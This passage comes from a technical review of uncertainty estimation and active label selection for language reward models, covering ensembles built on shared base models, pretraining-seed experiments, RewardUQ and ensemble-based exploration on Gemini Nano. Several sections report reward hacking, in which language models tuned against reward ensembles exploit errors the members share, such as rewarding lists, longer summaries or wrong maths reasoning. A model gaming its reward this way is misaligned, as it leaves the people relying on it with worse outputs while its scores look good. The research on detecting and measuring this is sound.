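If a model can predict most answers with confidence, the average of p(1 − p) is small and random selection wastes many labels. On 21 real datasets, Mussmann and Liang found that least confidence needed at most a third as many labels as random selection when the final error rate was below 10%. For a calibrated model, this average is at least half the error rate. The 417-million-parameter reward model had an error rate of about 38% after training on all the labels, so the average would be at least 0.19 and the ratio at most about 1.3. A reward model is more complicated than logistic regression, and the formula does not cover selection by variance, but it suggests that least confidence could not have improved much on random selection on this data, however good the uncertainty estimates were.

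The test chose from only 16 comparisons at a time, but this was still slightly more selective than the 2017 system, which kept one pair in ten. A small pool matters most if useful comparisons are rare. If 1 in 100 were especially informative, a pool of 16 would contain at least one only 15% of the time, and even a perfect rule could not choose one more often than that. Gleave and Irving also point out that every pair already existed. A system that wrote new pairs of summaries might produce more informative ones.

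Larger base models do not seem to change the result on Reddit posts. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used the same data with base models of 7, 70 and 140 billion parameters in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. They selected comparisons by mutual information, which they treat as equivalent to Gleave and Irving's variance rule, although the two can rank comparisons differently. Selecting this way did no better than random selection at any size. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it did help on news summaries, where Gleave and Irving had found no benefit.

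Melo and colleagues argue that such rules pick redundant comparisons when they choose many at once. Their method, which also favors varied prompts, later needed about a third fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit data. Redundancy probably explains less of the 2022 result, because Gleave and Irving drew a new random set of 16 for every choice, which makes it harder for a rule to keep picking near-copies of the same comparison.

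Both sets of experiments involve only summarization. The posts cover many topics, but the task is always to judge a short summary, and a random sample may represent such a task quite well. Gleave and Irving wanted tests on more varied tasks, such as open-ended dialogue. They also proposed estimating the best result any selection rule could achieve on the summaries, for example by repeatedly adding whichever comparison most improved accuracy on held-out data. This would directly test whether some comparisons are much more informative than others.

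### Proposed remedies

If a shared base model is the problem, the most direct fix is to pretrain several models. Gleave and Irving suggest that several smaller models may estimate uncertainty better than one large one. They also suggest building uncertainty into a single model during pretraining, for instance with dropout.

The compute and storage needed for an ensemble of large models are a serious obstacle. Irving told AXRP that DeepMind had only one copy of Chinchilla, its 70-billion-parameter model, which had taken months to train. Building an ensemble from that copy by fine-tuning a fifth of its parameters for each member would still require 28 gigabytes of storage per member, or 280 gigabytes for ten.

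Gleave and Irving also proposed much larger ensembles, guessing from the rising correlation that thousands of members might be enough. Each member could change only the network's bias terms, a small fraction of its parameters, which would save memory. Another option is a linear hypermodel, which learns to turn random noise into network weights and so can generate as many members as needed.

However, adding more members may help less than hoped. If predictions are normally distributed, a variance computed from 3 members is typically off by about 100%, and one computed from 42 members by about 22%. Most of the sampling error is therefore gone at 42, and extra members cannot correct a mistake that all of them share.

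More recent work suggests improving the starting model instead. *RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble with two other ways of estimating uncertainty and found that none was consistently best. Model size and starting point mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the backbone fixed did much better when they started from a model already trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. *RewardUQ* did not test whether better uncertainty estimates reduce the number of labels needed. A new project may also have no such model for its task.

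## How much reward models built on one base model disagree

Testing the conjecture about a shared base model requires several base models that differ only by chance. Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, trained such a set. They studied reward hacking, in which a language model learns to exploit a reward model's errors, and did not choose comparisons for people to label. But they measured how much reward models disagree when they share a base model and when they do not.

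### Twenty-five reward models for each task

They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The copies of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of web text used for training. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, again with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. Some pairs of these models share a pretraining run and differ only in fine-tuning, like the members of most language reward ensembles, while other pairs come from different pretraining runs.

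One task used human comparisons of the Reddit summaries from the 2022 experiment, and another used human comparisons of a digital assistant's replies in a conversation. In the third, the models judged whether a summary was factually consistent with a news article.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out labels, so accuracy alone would give a developer little reason to prefer one seed to another. At 3 billion parameters, they agreed with the labelers on 71.4% of the summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across the 25 models, and on 69.2% of the dialogue comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

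The models differed much more on new responses from a language model. In one test, each reward model scored a set of responses to the same prompt. The table shows how often two reward models ranked different responses highest, calculated from the agreement rates that Eisenstein and colleagues report.

| Task and model size | 2 responses, same pretraining run | 2 responses, different runs | 16 responses, same run | 16 responses, different runs |
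|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 10% | 19% | 31% | 55% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 11% | 22% | 35% | 61% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 14% | 22% | 43% | 60% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 12% | 20% | 38% | 59% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 13% | 19% | 42% | 59% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 14% | 19% | 45% | 56% |

With 16 responses, models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses first more than half the time, for both tasks and at every size. The columns for two responses are more relevant to choosing which comparisons to label, because a labeler also sees two. Models from the same run disagreed about the better response in 10 to 14% of pairs, compared with 19 to 22% for models from different runs. An ensemble built on one base model therefore misses much of the disagreement that varying the pretraining seed would reveal.

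The gap narrows as the models grow. For summaries, models from different runs disagreed on twice as many pairs as models from a shared run at 220 million parameters, but only about 1.6 times as many at 3 billion. For dialogue, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.3. Nearly all of the change comes from models with a shared run, which disagreed more at larger sizes. Three sizes are too few to say whether the gap would keep narrowing in today's much larger models.

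Another measurement shows a gap at every model size between reward models that share a pretraining run and those that don't. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best of up to 64 summaries and had the others score its choice. At 3 billion parameters, a random summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 averaged 2.88 from the model that picked it, 2.63 from models from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 from models from different runs. The improvement over a random summary was therefore 89% as large when scored by models from the same run, and only 76% as large when scored by models from other runs. Some of a reward model's overrating seems to come from its pretraining, so other models from the same run share it.

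These results support Gleave and Irving's conjecture that sharing a base model makes reward models more alike. Gleave and Irving also conjectured that disagreement among more varied reward models would predict error better than it did in 2022, when the correlation was weak, but Eisenstein and colleagues did not measure that.

### Errors that every member shares

Even models from different pretraining runs agree far more often than they would if their errors were independent. A dialogue model with 3 billion parameters disagrees with the labeler on about 31% of comparisons. If two such models made errors independently, they would disagree with each other on 2 × 0.31 × 0.69 = 43% of comparisons. In the table, they disagree on 19% when they come from different pretraining runs and 14% when they share one.

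When two models disagree about a pair, exactly one of them contradicts the label. If the rates in the table also held for the labeled comparisons, each model would share about 21 of its 31 errors per hundred comparisons with a model from a different pretraining run, and about 24 with a model from the same run. This calculation is rough because the disagreement rates come from newly generated responses. Many of the shared "errors" must also come from noisy labels, which no reward model could predict. Still, the calculation suggests that changing the pretraining seed exposes only a small part of the models' shared errors.

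Eisenstein and colleagues found specific mistakes of this kind by tuning language models against the reward models and examining how the outputs changed. Tuning for helpfulness produced more and more answers formatted as lists. In the human data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, so people showed no preference for them. After tuning, the share rose to roughly half for three of the five ensemble members and for the ensemble's average, even though each member came from a different pretraining run. Summaries tuned for quality doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Summaries tuned for factual consistency became short and left out numbers. In each case, all the members rewarded the change.

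They also show one reply from the dialogue task that was far too long and did not answer the user, yet every member of the ensemble scored it as good.

Suppose a labeler would prefer a short, direct answer to such a reply, but five members give the long reply probabilities of 0.88, 0.90, 0.91, 0.89 and 0.92 of being preferred. The variance is 0.0002, against 0.128 for pair B in the earlier example. Mutual information is also close to zero, and least confidence ranks the pair low because the mean of 0.90 is far from 0.5. As long as the pool holds more disputed pairs, none of these rules will send the pair to a labeler, and the members' mistake goes uncorrected. Random selection would be as likely to choose this pair as any other.

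Labelers might still expose the mistake indirectly. If the members also overrate length in pairs they disagree on for other reasons, those pairs do reach labelers, and training on the answers may weaken the preference for length everywhere. How often this happens has to be tested separately, because neither accuracy nor variance measures it.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but are falsely confident far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They expect the same weakness in dropout and in epistemic neural networks, which express uncertainty through an extra random input, because neither method accounts for how far an input is from the training data.

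*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same pattern with other evaluators. It trained a language model on the combined judgement of several language models, without using correct answers. Training at first raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With longer training, the ensemble's reward kept rising but accuracy fell, because the model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong.

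#### Why the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no calculation on the members' scores can detect an error common to all of them. Suppose every member gives long answers two extra points. The scores would be the same whether long answers really are two points better or no better, so nothing computed from them can show whether the members are right. That requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a human label. Selecting by disagreement therefore keeps labels away from comparisons where the members share an error, which the scores alone cannot reveal.

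They also give formulas for how much is lost. Suppose J members have errors of equal variance σ², any two errors have a correlation of ρ on average, and the members have no separate offsets. Then

expected variance across members = σ² × (1 − ρ) × (J − 1) / J,

effective number of members = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

The variance across members and the variance of the ensemble's average error add up to σ². Whatever part of the error does not appear as disagreement stays in the average. For an ensemble of five:

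| Correlation between errors | Share of error variance visible as disagreement | Effective number of members | Limit with unlimited members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 5.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 64% | 2.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 1.7 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even thousands of members would be only as useful as two independent ones. This is a reason not to use the very large ensembles that Gleave and Irving proposed, unless the extra members also lower the correlation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar result for tuning. If the members share a bias, the tuned model approaches one tuned to the biased reward as the ensemble grows. The paper names a common base model as one likely source of such bias.

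### Disagreement that comes from arbitrary offsets

Raw scores can also overstate disagreement in an ensemble, because adding a constant to all of a member's scores doesn't change its predictions. The constant can differ between prompts, so subtracting each member's average score across all prompts doesn't solve the problem.

Take two members and two comparisons:

| | Pair E | Pair F |
|---|---|---|
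| Member 1's scores | 2.0 and 1.0 | 0.4 and −0.4 |
| Member 2's scores | 7.0 and 6.0 | −0.4 and 0.4 |
| Variance of the first response's score | 6.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted probabilities for the first response | 0.73 and 0.73 | 0.69 and 0.31 |
| Variance of the probabilities | 0 | 0.036 |

The members agree completely on comparison E and disagree about which response is better in comparison F, but ranking comparisons by the variance of raw scores would send E to a labeler first.

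Eisenstein and colleagues fix this during training by adding a penalty to the loss for each comparison:

η × (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where η is a small number, 0.01 in their experiments. The penalty is zero when the two scores add up to zero. In pair E, the sums are 3 for member 1 and 13 for member 2, so the penalties are 0.09 and 1.69. Subtracting 1.5 from member 1's scores and 6.5 from member 2's removes both penalties and leaves the predictions unchanged. Each member then scores the responses 0.5 and −0.5, and the false disagreement disappears. Pair F already satisfies the condition, so its real disagreement remains.

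Afrin and Shihab derive a formula for expected disagreement that has a separate term for these prompt offsets. They note that putting all the judges on a common scale once, across the whole dataset, does not remove this term.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) measures disagreement among ten reward heads that share one backbone. Banerjee and colleagues first trained Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, with one reward head on about 50,000 comparisons. Then they froze the backbone, attached nine more heads and trained all ten on the same data. Across four groups of test prompts, the variance of the ten scores for one response averaged more than 4. To rule out offsets between heads, they also computed the variance of the difference between the scores of the two responses to a prompt, which was substantial too.

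That check removes the offsets, but score differences can still vary widely among heads that agree on which response is better. If one head scores the first response 4 points above the second and another scores it 8 points above, the variance of the difference is 4, but both heads strongly favor the first response, with predicted probabilities of 0.98 and 0.9997.

Another reason for caution is that some of the spread among the heads may reflect how early their training stopped. Each head was a single linear layer on a frozen backbone, so its training loss is convex. With enough training, ten heads that learn from the same data should therefore end up with nearly the same predictions, wherever they started. Banerjee and colleagues trained them for only half a pass through the data. The spread may still carry some information, because the effect of the random starting values lasts longest where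 the data constrain the heads least.

### Four estimators compared in RewardUQ

The experiments so far measure how much reward models disagree. *RewardUQ* examines whether a reward model's reported uncertainty matches its mistakes, using the same tests for four estimators. Each estimator gives a response a score r and an uncertainty u.

- **Small heads.** Twenty small networks, each with two layers of 128 units, take the output of one frozen backbone. The score is their average and the uncertainty is their standard deviation. Training includes the centering penalty.
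- **LoRA adapters.** Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to each layer. Eight members each have their own corrections and their own linear head, so they can differ throughout the network without eight full copies of it.
- **Dropout.** A single model, tuned with DPO, computes the implicit reward twenty times with dropout in its last internal layer. The spread of the twenty values is the uncertainty.
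- **Bayesian linear head.** One linear head sits on a frozen backbone. Instead of several sets of weights, the method keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the weights.

The Bayesian head needs no members at all. Write z for the list of numbers that the backbone produces for a prompt and response. The uncertainty is

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + the sum over training comparisons of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

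Here λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. H records the directions in which the two responses in each past comparison differed. The uncertainty u is small if a new response points in a direction that past comparisons covered well, and large if they hardly covered it. H does not include the labels, so u depends on which responses people compared, not on which they preferred.

The formula also has a form of the offset problem. Whatever two responses to a prompt have in common cancels in z⁺ − z⁻, so H contains no information about it. The uncertainty of a single response can therefore be large for a reason that doesn't affect any comparison. A selection rule can avoid this by replacing z in the formula with the difference in z between two new responses.

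#### Measuring accuracy, calibration and confidence together

*RewardUQ* turns a response's score r and uncertainty u into an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β sets the width. Suppose β is 2, two responses score 1.0 and 0.2, and both have an uncertainty of 0.3. Their intervals run from 0.4 to 1.6 and from −0.4 to 0.8. Because these overlap, *RewardUQ* counts the prediction as unconfident. The predicted probability that a labeler prefers the first response is 0.69. The upper bound on that probability is 0.88, calculated from the top of the first interval and the bottom of the second. The lower bound is 0.40, calculated from the bottom of the first and the top of the second.

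Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the response people preferred has the higher score. *RewardUQ* measures calibration by grouping predictions of similar size and averaging the gap between prediction and outcome over the groups. For the bounds, it counts only violations, such as an upper bound of 0.7 in a group where people chose the response 80% of the time.

The ranking score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalizes confidence in wrong ones. If T predictions are right and F are wrong, and the model is confident in CT of the right ones and CF of the wrong ones, then

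score = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT).

The experiments set α to 0.2. If α were 0, only the difference between the two rates of confidence would matter, so an inaccurate model could rank as high as an accurate one. If α were 1, a model that was always confident would be ranked only by its accuracy.

Suppose two models both get 80 of 100 comparisons right. The first is confident in 48 of its 80 correct predictions and 4 of its 20 wrong ones, so it scores 48/84 − 4/36 = 0.46. The second is confident in all 100, so it scores 80/84 − 20/36 = 0.40. The first ranks higher because it is confident less often when it is wrong than when it is right.

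#### What mattered more than the estimator

*RewardUQ* tested Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and versions with up to 8 billion that their developers had already tuned as reward models. It tested LoRA and dropout only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation they required. All tests used RewardBench, a public collection of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning.

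The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the small heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback, the smallest of the three training sets. Model size and starting point mattered more than the choice of estimator. When they started from a general-purpose model, the two frozen-backbone methods did worse than LoRA and dropout, which change the model or start from a version that DPO has changed. A frozen backbone can't learn new features, which is probably why these two methods gained so much from starting with a model already tuned for reward modeling.

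The ranking score improved less and less as models got larger. Confidence in correct predictions rose with size faster than confidence in wrong ones fell, and *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing returns to overconfidence. This matters for choosing which comparisons to label because a rule based on uncertainty will skip confident mistakes. The calibration error of the small heads' bounds also rose sharply on the 32-billion-parameter general-purpose model.

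*RewardUQ* did not test selecting comparisons for labeling, and its ranking score cannot show how well selection would work. The score only takes into account whether each prediction is confident, while a selection rule has to pick out, from thousands of comparisons with unconfident predictions, the ones whose labels would improve the model most.

If all twenty heads start from an existing reward model, as advised, they also inherit its mistakes, and training on a few thousand new comparisons may not undo what that model learned from millions.

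### Making the members more different

Pretraining several large models is expensive, so recent work has tried cheaper ways to make the models in an ensemble differ. Two methods change the data or the number of trainable weights. Both concern ensembles of language models that write responses, not ensembles of reward models.

*POETS* (2026) gives each ensemble member its own LoRA head on a shared network and a random weight for every training example, so some examples count several times for one member and not at all for another. The members became much more alike as these weights moved towards equality. Raising the LoRA rank from 16 to 256 made the members differ more. In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), members that started with the same parameters trained on separate portions of the data, and their answers to mathematics problems soon diverged.

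These results look more promising than Gleave and Irving's experiment, in which different labels had a small, statistically insignificant effect. But both papers measure how much the members' outputs vary, which is easy to increase, for instance by adding noise. This variation helps a selection rule only if it is greatest where the members are likely to be wrong.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of eight reward models built from versions of Llama-3-8B. Models are added one at a time to reduce the remaining gap between the ensemble's predictions and the share of people who chose each response. The eight models have clearly different preferences. Their disagreement is meant to reproduce disagreement among people, so picking the pairs with the highest variance in this ensemble would select for aleatoric uncertainty.

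Using base models from different developers is a more direct remedy, and many are now available. *BaseReward* (2025) combined reward models built on two base models that handle both images and text, then added a third built on Qwen 3, which raised average accuracy on text comparisons from 80.7% to 82.7%. The third model also differed in being trained only on text, so the gain may come from its training data as much as from its base model.

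*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the base model matters. The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same comparisons and settings. They then used each reward model to score every word in the models' shared vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama reward models favored words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma reward models favored words about love and relationships. The original language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words.

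More labels reduced the difference, but slowly. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. The Llama and Gemma models became close only after roughly 100,000 comparisons, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. Gleave and Irving's selection test used only 4,096 human labels. With that few, an ensemble built on one base model would probably keep most of the base model's preferences, and its members would hardly disagree about them.

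A mixed ensemble would expose such preferences, but not every difference between base models is an error. People also disagree about whether love or freedom is the greatest thing, so choosing comparisons by how much the models disagree might use labels on matters of taste.

The choice of base model also affects which responses a reward model scores highly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models rank responses written by their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for the training data. An ensemble is often built on the same base model as the language model it judges, in which case all its members may overrate that model's responses.

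Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, keep the ensemble fixed and search for comparisons on which its members disagree. One language model writes a response that should be hard to dispute, and a second is given that response and writes an alternative meant to make the members' predictions vary as much as possible. In small experiments with an artificial judge, training the two models this way increased the share of comparisons on which the members disagreed and their average prediction was the opposite of the judge's preference. Formenti and colleagues note that disagreement is only a rough guide to error, since the members may agree on the wrong answer or disagree while their average is right.

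## Ensembles of small reward heads on Gemini Nano

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind reported large label savings in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*. They put ten small reward heads on a single frozen language model and used them to choose which two responses a labeler compares. These reward models share even more of one base model than those in the 2022 ensemble that failed to beat random selection on Reddit summaries. The method follows an experiment on text classification by some of the same researchers and Geoffrey Irving, who had also worked on the 2022 test.

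### A forerunner on text classification

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Asghari and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned BERT, a Google language model with just over 100 million parameters. They used the classification tasks of GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. In one of these tasks, MNLI, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. At each training step, a selection rule picked 4 out of 40 randomly drawn examples to train on.

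The uncertainty estimates came from an epistemic neural network. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) defines this as a network f(x, z) with an extra random input z, called the epistemic index. If the prediction for x changes with z, more data might settle the answer, while any uncertainty that remains when the prediction is the same for every z counts as aleatoric. An ensemble of K models is a special case in which z is a random integer from 1 to K that selects the model.

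For BERT they used a cheaper design called an epinet, which adds two small networks to the large one:

f(x, z) = base(x) + learned(φ(x), z) + fixed(φ(x), z),

where φ(x) is the output of BERT's last hidden layer. The fixed network has random weights that never change, and it makes the initial predictions vary with z. Training teaches the learned network to cancel this variation wherever the labels determine the answer, so it remains only where they don't. One pass through BERT is enough for any number of values of z.

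Averaged over the GLUE tasks, models trained on examples selected by variance or mutual information matched a BERT model trained on the full dataset with half as many labels. The two selection rules performed almost identically. The epinet did not help when it trained on randomly selected examples, so the reduction in labels came from the selection. Choosing the examples an ordinary BERT model was least certain about sometimes sped up learning at first, but on MNLI the accuracy then leveled off below that of the model trained on the full dataset.

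An ordinary ensemble and dropout also saved labels, though they needed more computation than the epinet. Osband and colleagues note that this contradicts the 2022 result. All their models started from the same pretrained BERT, so a shared starting point doesn't always stop an ensemble from saving labels. But GLUE questions have an intended answer, and the paper describes MNLI as free of noisy labels, while people often disagree about which of two summaries is better.

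### Ten heads and a pull towards their starting weights

The base model in the 2024 experiment was Gemini Nano, the smallest model in Google's Gemini family. It turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, and its weights never change. Each of the ten reward heads is a network with two layers of 128 units that turns this list into a score. The heads start from different random weights and all train on the same labels. Their loss is

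loss = λ‖θ − θ₀‖ − (1/10) × the sum over heads and comparisons of log sigmoid(r_k(x, y⁺) − r_k(x, y⁻)),

where θ contains the weights of all ten heads, θ₀ contains their random starting values, and r_k is the score from head k. The second term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over the heads, and it makes every head fit the labels. The first term grows as the weights move away from their starting values, so it acts as an anchor. Ordinary regularization would pull all ten heads towards zero, and therefore towards each other.

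A linear model with a single weight shows the effect exactly. Suppose member k starts at weight a_k and learns from examples with inputs x and outcomes y, using squared error and a squared anchor penalty. Training then ends at

weight of member k = (sum of xy + λa_k) / (sum of x² + λ).

The members differ only in the term λa_k, so training multiplies the initial gap between any two of them by λ / (sum of x² + λ). With λ = 1, the gap keeps its full size when there are no data, shrinks to a tenth when the sum of x² reaches 9, and to a hundredth when it reaches 99. If the penalty pulled every weight towards zero instead, all the a_k would be zero and the members would be identical, even with no data. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear regression with any number of weights. Heads with two hidden layers can keep some differences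 without an anchor, because their training can end at different weights.

Anchoring alone can make an ensemble overconfident. If the noise and the initial uncertainty both have a variance of 1 and the sum of x² is 9, the correct standard deviation for the weight is 0.32, but the anchored members have a spread of only 0.10. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* proves that adding separate random noise to each member's training outcomes corrects this exactly. The Gemini Nano heads are trained without this noise. This may matter little for choosing comparisons, since a selection rule depends only on where the uncertainty is largest.

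The same paper tested ensembles of image classifiers, giving each member its own fixed random network, which has a similar effect to an anchor. The random networks clearly improved uncertainty estimates on ordinary image data. They made almost no difference after the researchers corrupted a quarter of the labels in half of the classes, but giving the members different weights on the training examples did help. Human preferences are also noisier on some comparisons than on others, so anchoring may be less effective for reward models than it was on images with clean labels.

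In the 2024 experiment, λ is inversely proportional to the number of labels collected, which lets the heads move further from their starting points as labels accumulate. After 32,000 labels, λ is a thousandth of what it was after the first 32.

### Four ways to choose two of 100 responses

Gemini Nano generated 100 candidate responses to each prompt, which made 4,950 possible pairs. Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the pair to label.

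Passive exploration is their name for random selection. It takes two different responses from the language model and ignores the reward model.

Boltzmann exploration uses a single reward model with no uncertainty estimate. It draws two different responses, giving each response a probability proportional to e^(r/τ), where r is its score and τ is a temperature. If three responses score 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 10 the probabilities are nearly equal, which is close to passive exploration. At 0.1 the response that scores 2 is almost certain to be drawn first. Low temperatures worked best, so in practice this rule compared the responses with the highest scores.

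Infomax uses the ten heads. It proceeds as follows:

1. Each head scores every response.
2. For each pair, the Bradley-Terry formula turns each head's two scores into a probability that a labeler prefers the first response.
3. The rule computes the variance of these probabilities across heads and picks the pair with the largest variance.

This is the variance rule that *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* tested on summaries, but here it compares pairs of responses to one prompt.

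Double Thompson sampling draws one head at random and takes the response that head scores highest. It then keeps drawing heads until one scores a different response highest, and takes that response as the second. After 30 failed attempts, it picks the second response at random. A response that no head scores highest is therefore rarely part of the pair.

#### An example in which the rules disagree

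Suppose three heads score three responses:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Head 2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | −1.0 |
| Head 3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

The probabilities that a labeler prefers the first response of each pair are then:

| | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Head 2 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Head 3 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
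| Variance | 0.007 | 0.033 | 0.037 |

Infomax picks B and C, because head 1 scores C nearly as high as B and the other two heads score C much lower than B. Double Thompson sampling always picks A and B here, since heads 1 and 3 rank A first and head 2 ranks B first.

Each label can be used to reweight the heads by Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example with five members. Before any label, A has the highest average score, at 2.17 compared with 2.13 for B. If the labeler compares B with C, A stays first whichever one they prefer. If the labeler compares A with B and prefers B, A's average falls to 2.14 and B's rises to 2.16, which puts B first. Infomax's choice, B and C, gives more information about which head is right, but only comparing A with B can change which response the system would give a user.

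### The experiment and its results

The prompts came from Anthropic's public dataset of requests for help. At each step the system took 32 prompts, chose one pair of responses for each, obtained 32 labels and trained the reward model further. It used only the latest 3,200 labels for training. Dwaracherla and colleagues averaged the results over five random seeds.

All the labels came from a preference simulator, a reward model built on Gemini Pro, which is much larger than Gemini Nano, and trained on Anthropic's human comparisons. It agreed with the human choice on about 75% of held-out comparisons. For each query it computed the Bradley-Terry probability and drew a random label from it, so the same query could get different labels. Two labels drawn for the same query agreed 62% of the time on average, as they would if the simulator picked one response about three times in four.

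The researchers tested each reward model without using it to retrain the language model. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts, and for each prompt the researchers picked the response that the reward model scored highest. The simulator then gave the probability that this response would be preferred to an ordinary Gemini Nano response. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

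Double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rates, and it needed only about 3,000 labels to match what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well in the early batches but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling. The researchers suggest that infomax kept seeking information whether or not it helped find good responses, as in the example above.

Boltzmann exploration also beat passive exploration, although it doesn't use uncertainty. Some of the saving must therefore come from asking about good responses, which any reward model can help find. The further gain from double Thompson sampling is better evidence that disagreement among the heads is useful.

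One prompt shows how disagreement can help. Double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann exploration eventually settled on different responses, and the simulator gave double Thompson sampling's response a 57.5% chance of being preferred. During training, the ensemble's average prediction for this comparison sometimes fell below 50%, but the heads disagreed enough that the better response remained a plausible winner, and the ensemble later corrected its prediction. The single reward model used for Boltzmann exploration made a similar mistake and did not correct it.

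Adding heads improved double Thompson sampling up to about ten heads, beyond which the gains were marginal. In separate tests of the single reward model, a wider network did not noticeably improve predictions. Every win-rate curve eventually flattened, possibly because the backbone was frozen. The researchers expect that training the backbone too would improve performance.

#### How to read the tenfold saving

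The number of labels saved can be large even when the difference in quality is small. If passive exploration has almost stopped improving, it may need thousands of extra labels to gain a fraction of a percentage point. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the saving could grow to several orders of magnitude with billions of labels, though they acknowledge that their plots are not conclusive. But if one curve levels off below another, the ratio of labels needed to reach the same quality grows without limit, even if the curves are close together.

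The limit of 3,200 stored labels may also make the saving look larger than it is, because a passive system that kept every label might have done better. A system that has collected 3,000 labels can still train on all of them, but by 30,000 it has discarded almost nine-tenths. Its weights still reflect some of what it learned from the discarded labels. The paper's list of tuned settings does not include this limit.

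Tuning would also be harder with human labelers. The researchers tried several learning rates, regularization strengths and numbers of training steps, and chose what worked best for each method. Infomax, for example, benefited from more training steps, while the other methods began to overfit. Repeating a run with a simulator takes no human time, but a project that pays for labels could not try so many settings.

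### Testing uncertainty with several labels at once

The accuracy of single predictions cannot show whether an ensemble's disagreement is informative. In the earlier example, the five members agreed about pair A and disagreed about pair B, but their average prediction was 0.5 for both, so any single label produces the same loss for either pair.

The pairs differ once the ensemble has to predict two labels for the same comparison. For each member, the probability that both labels favor the first response is p_k². Averaging over the members gives

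probability that both labels favor the first response = m² + variance across members,

where m is the mean prediction. This is 0.25 for pair A and 0.25 + 0.128 = 0.378 for pair B. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the labels that actually occur. If two labelers both choose the first response, the losses are 1.39 and 0.97, so disagreement earns a better score. If labelers really do choose at random, the expected losses are 1.39 and 1.54, and disagreement earns a worse one. The test therefore rewards disagreement only where people's answers turn out to be consistent.

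*Epistemic Neural Networks* gives a theoretical reason to care about such joint predictions. A system that predicts single labels almost perfectly can still make decisions no better than random guessing, but a small joint loss guarantees decisions close to the best possible.

Joint predictions are difficult to test on randomly chosen inputs, because most of the inputs are unrelated and knowing the label of one helps little in predicting the next. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) found that, on a simple problem with five dimensions, even testing 10,000 inputs at once did not clearly separate a perfect model from an uninformed one. Its solution, dyadic sampling, picks two inputs at random and then draws repeatedly from those two, ten times in the paper's experiments. Repeating a single input would not be enough, because a model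 that treated every label as governed by the same unknown probability, whatever the input, could then get a perfect score.

After 40,000 labels, the ten heads and a single reward model had similar losses on individual comparisons of responses, but the ten heads had a much lower dyadic loss. Dwaracherla and colleagues call this a sanity check. That is a fair description, because a single model has to treat repeated labels as independent, which makes it easy to beat on dyadic loss. They did not report the same test for heads without anchors, and they had used the dyadic loss to choose learning rates. The test also can't show whether disagreement is highest on the comparisons where the ensemble makes its largest errors, which the 2022 oracle test measured.

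### Why the result differs from 2022

The two experiments differ in almost every part of the design:

| | 2022 experiment | 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | One model, with every layer fine-tuned separately for each member | One model, frozen and shared by all members |
| Source of differences | New output layers and different label weights | New heads with two hidden layers |
| Anchor to starting weights | No | Yes |
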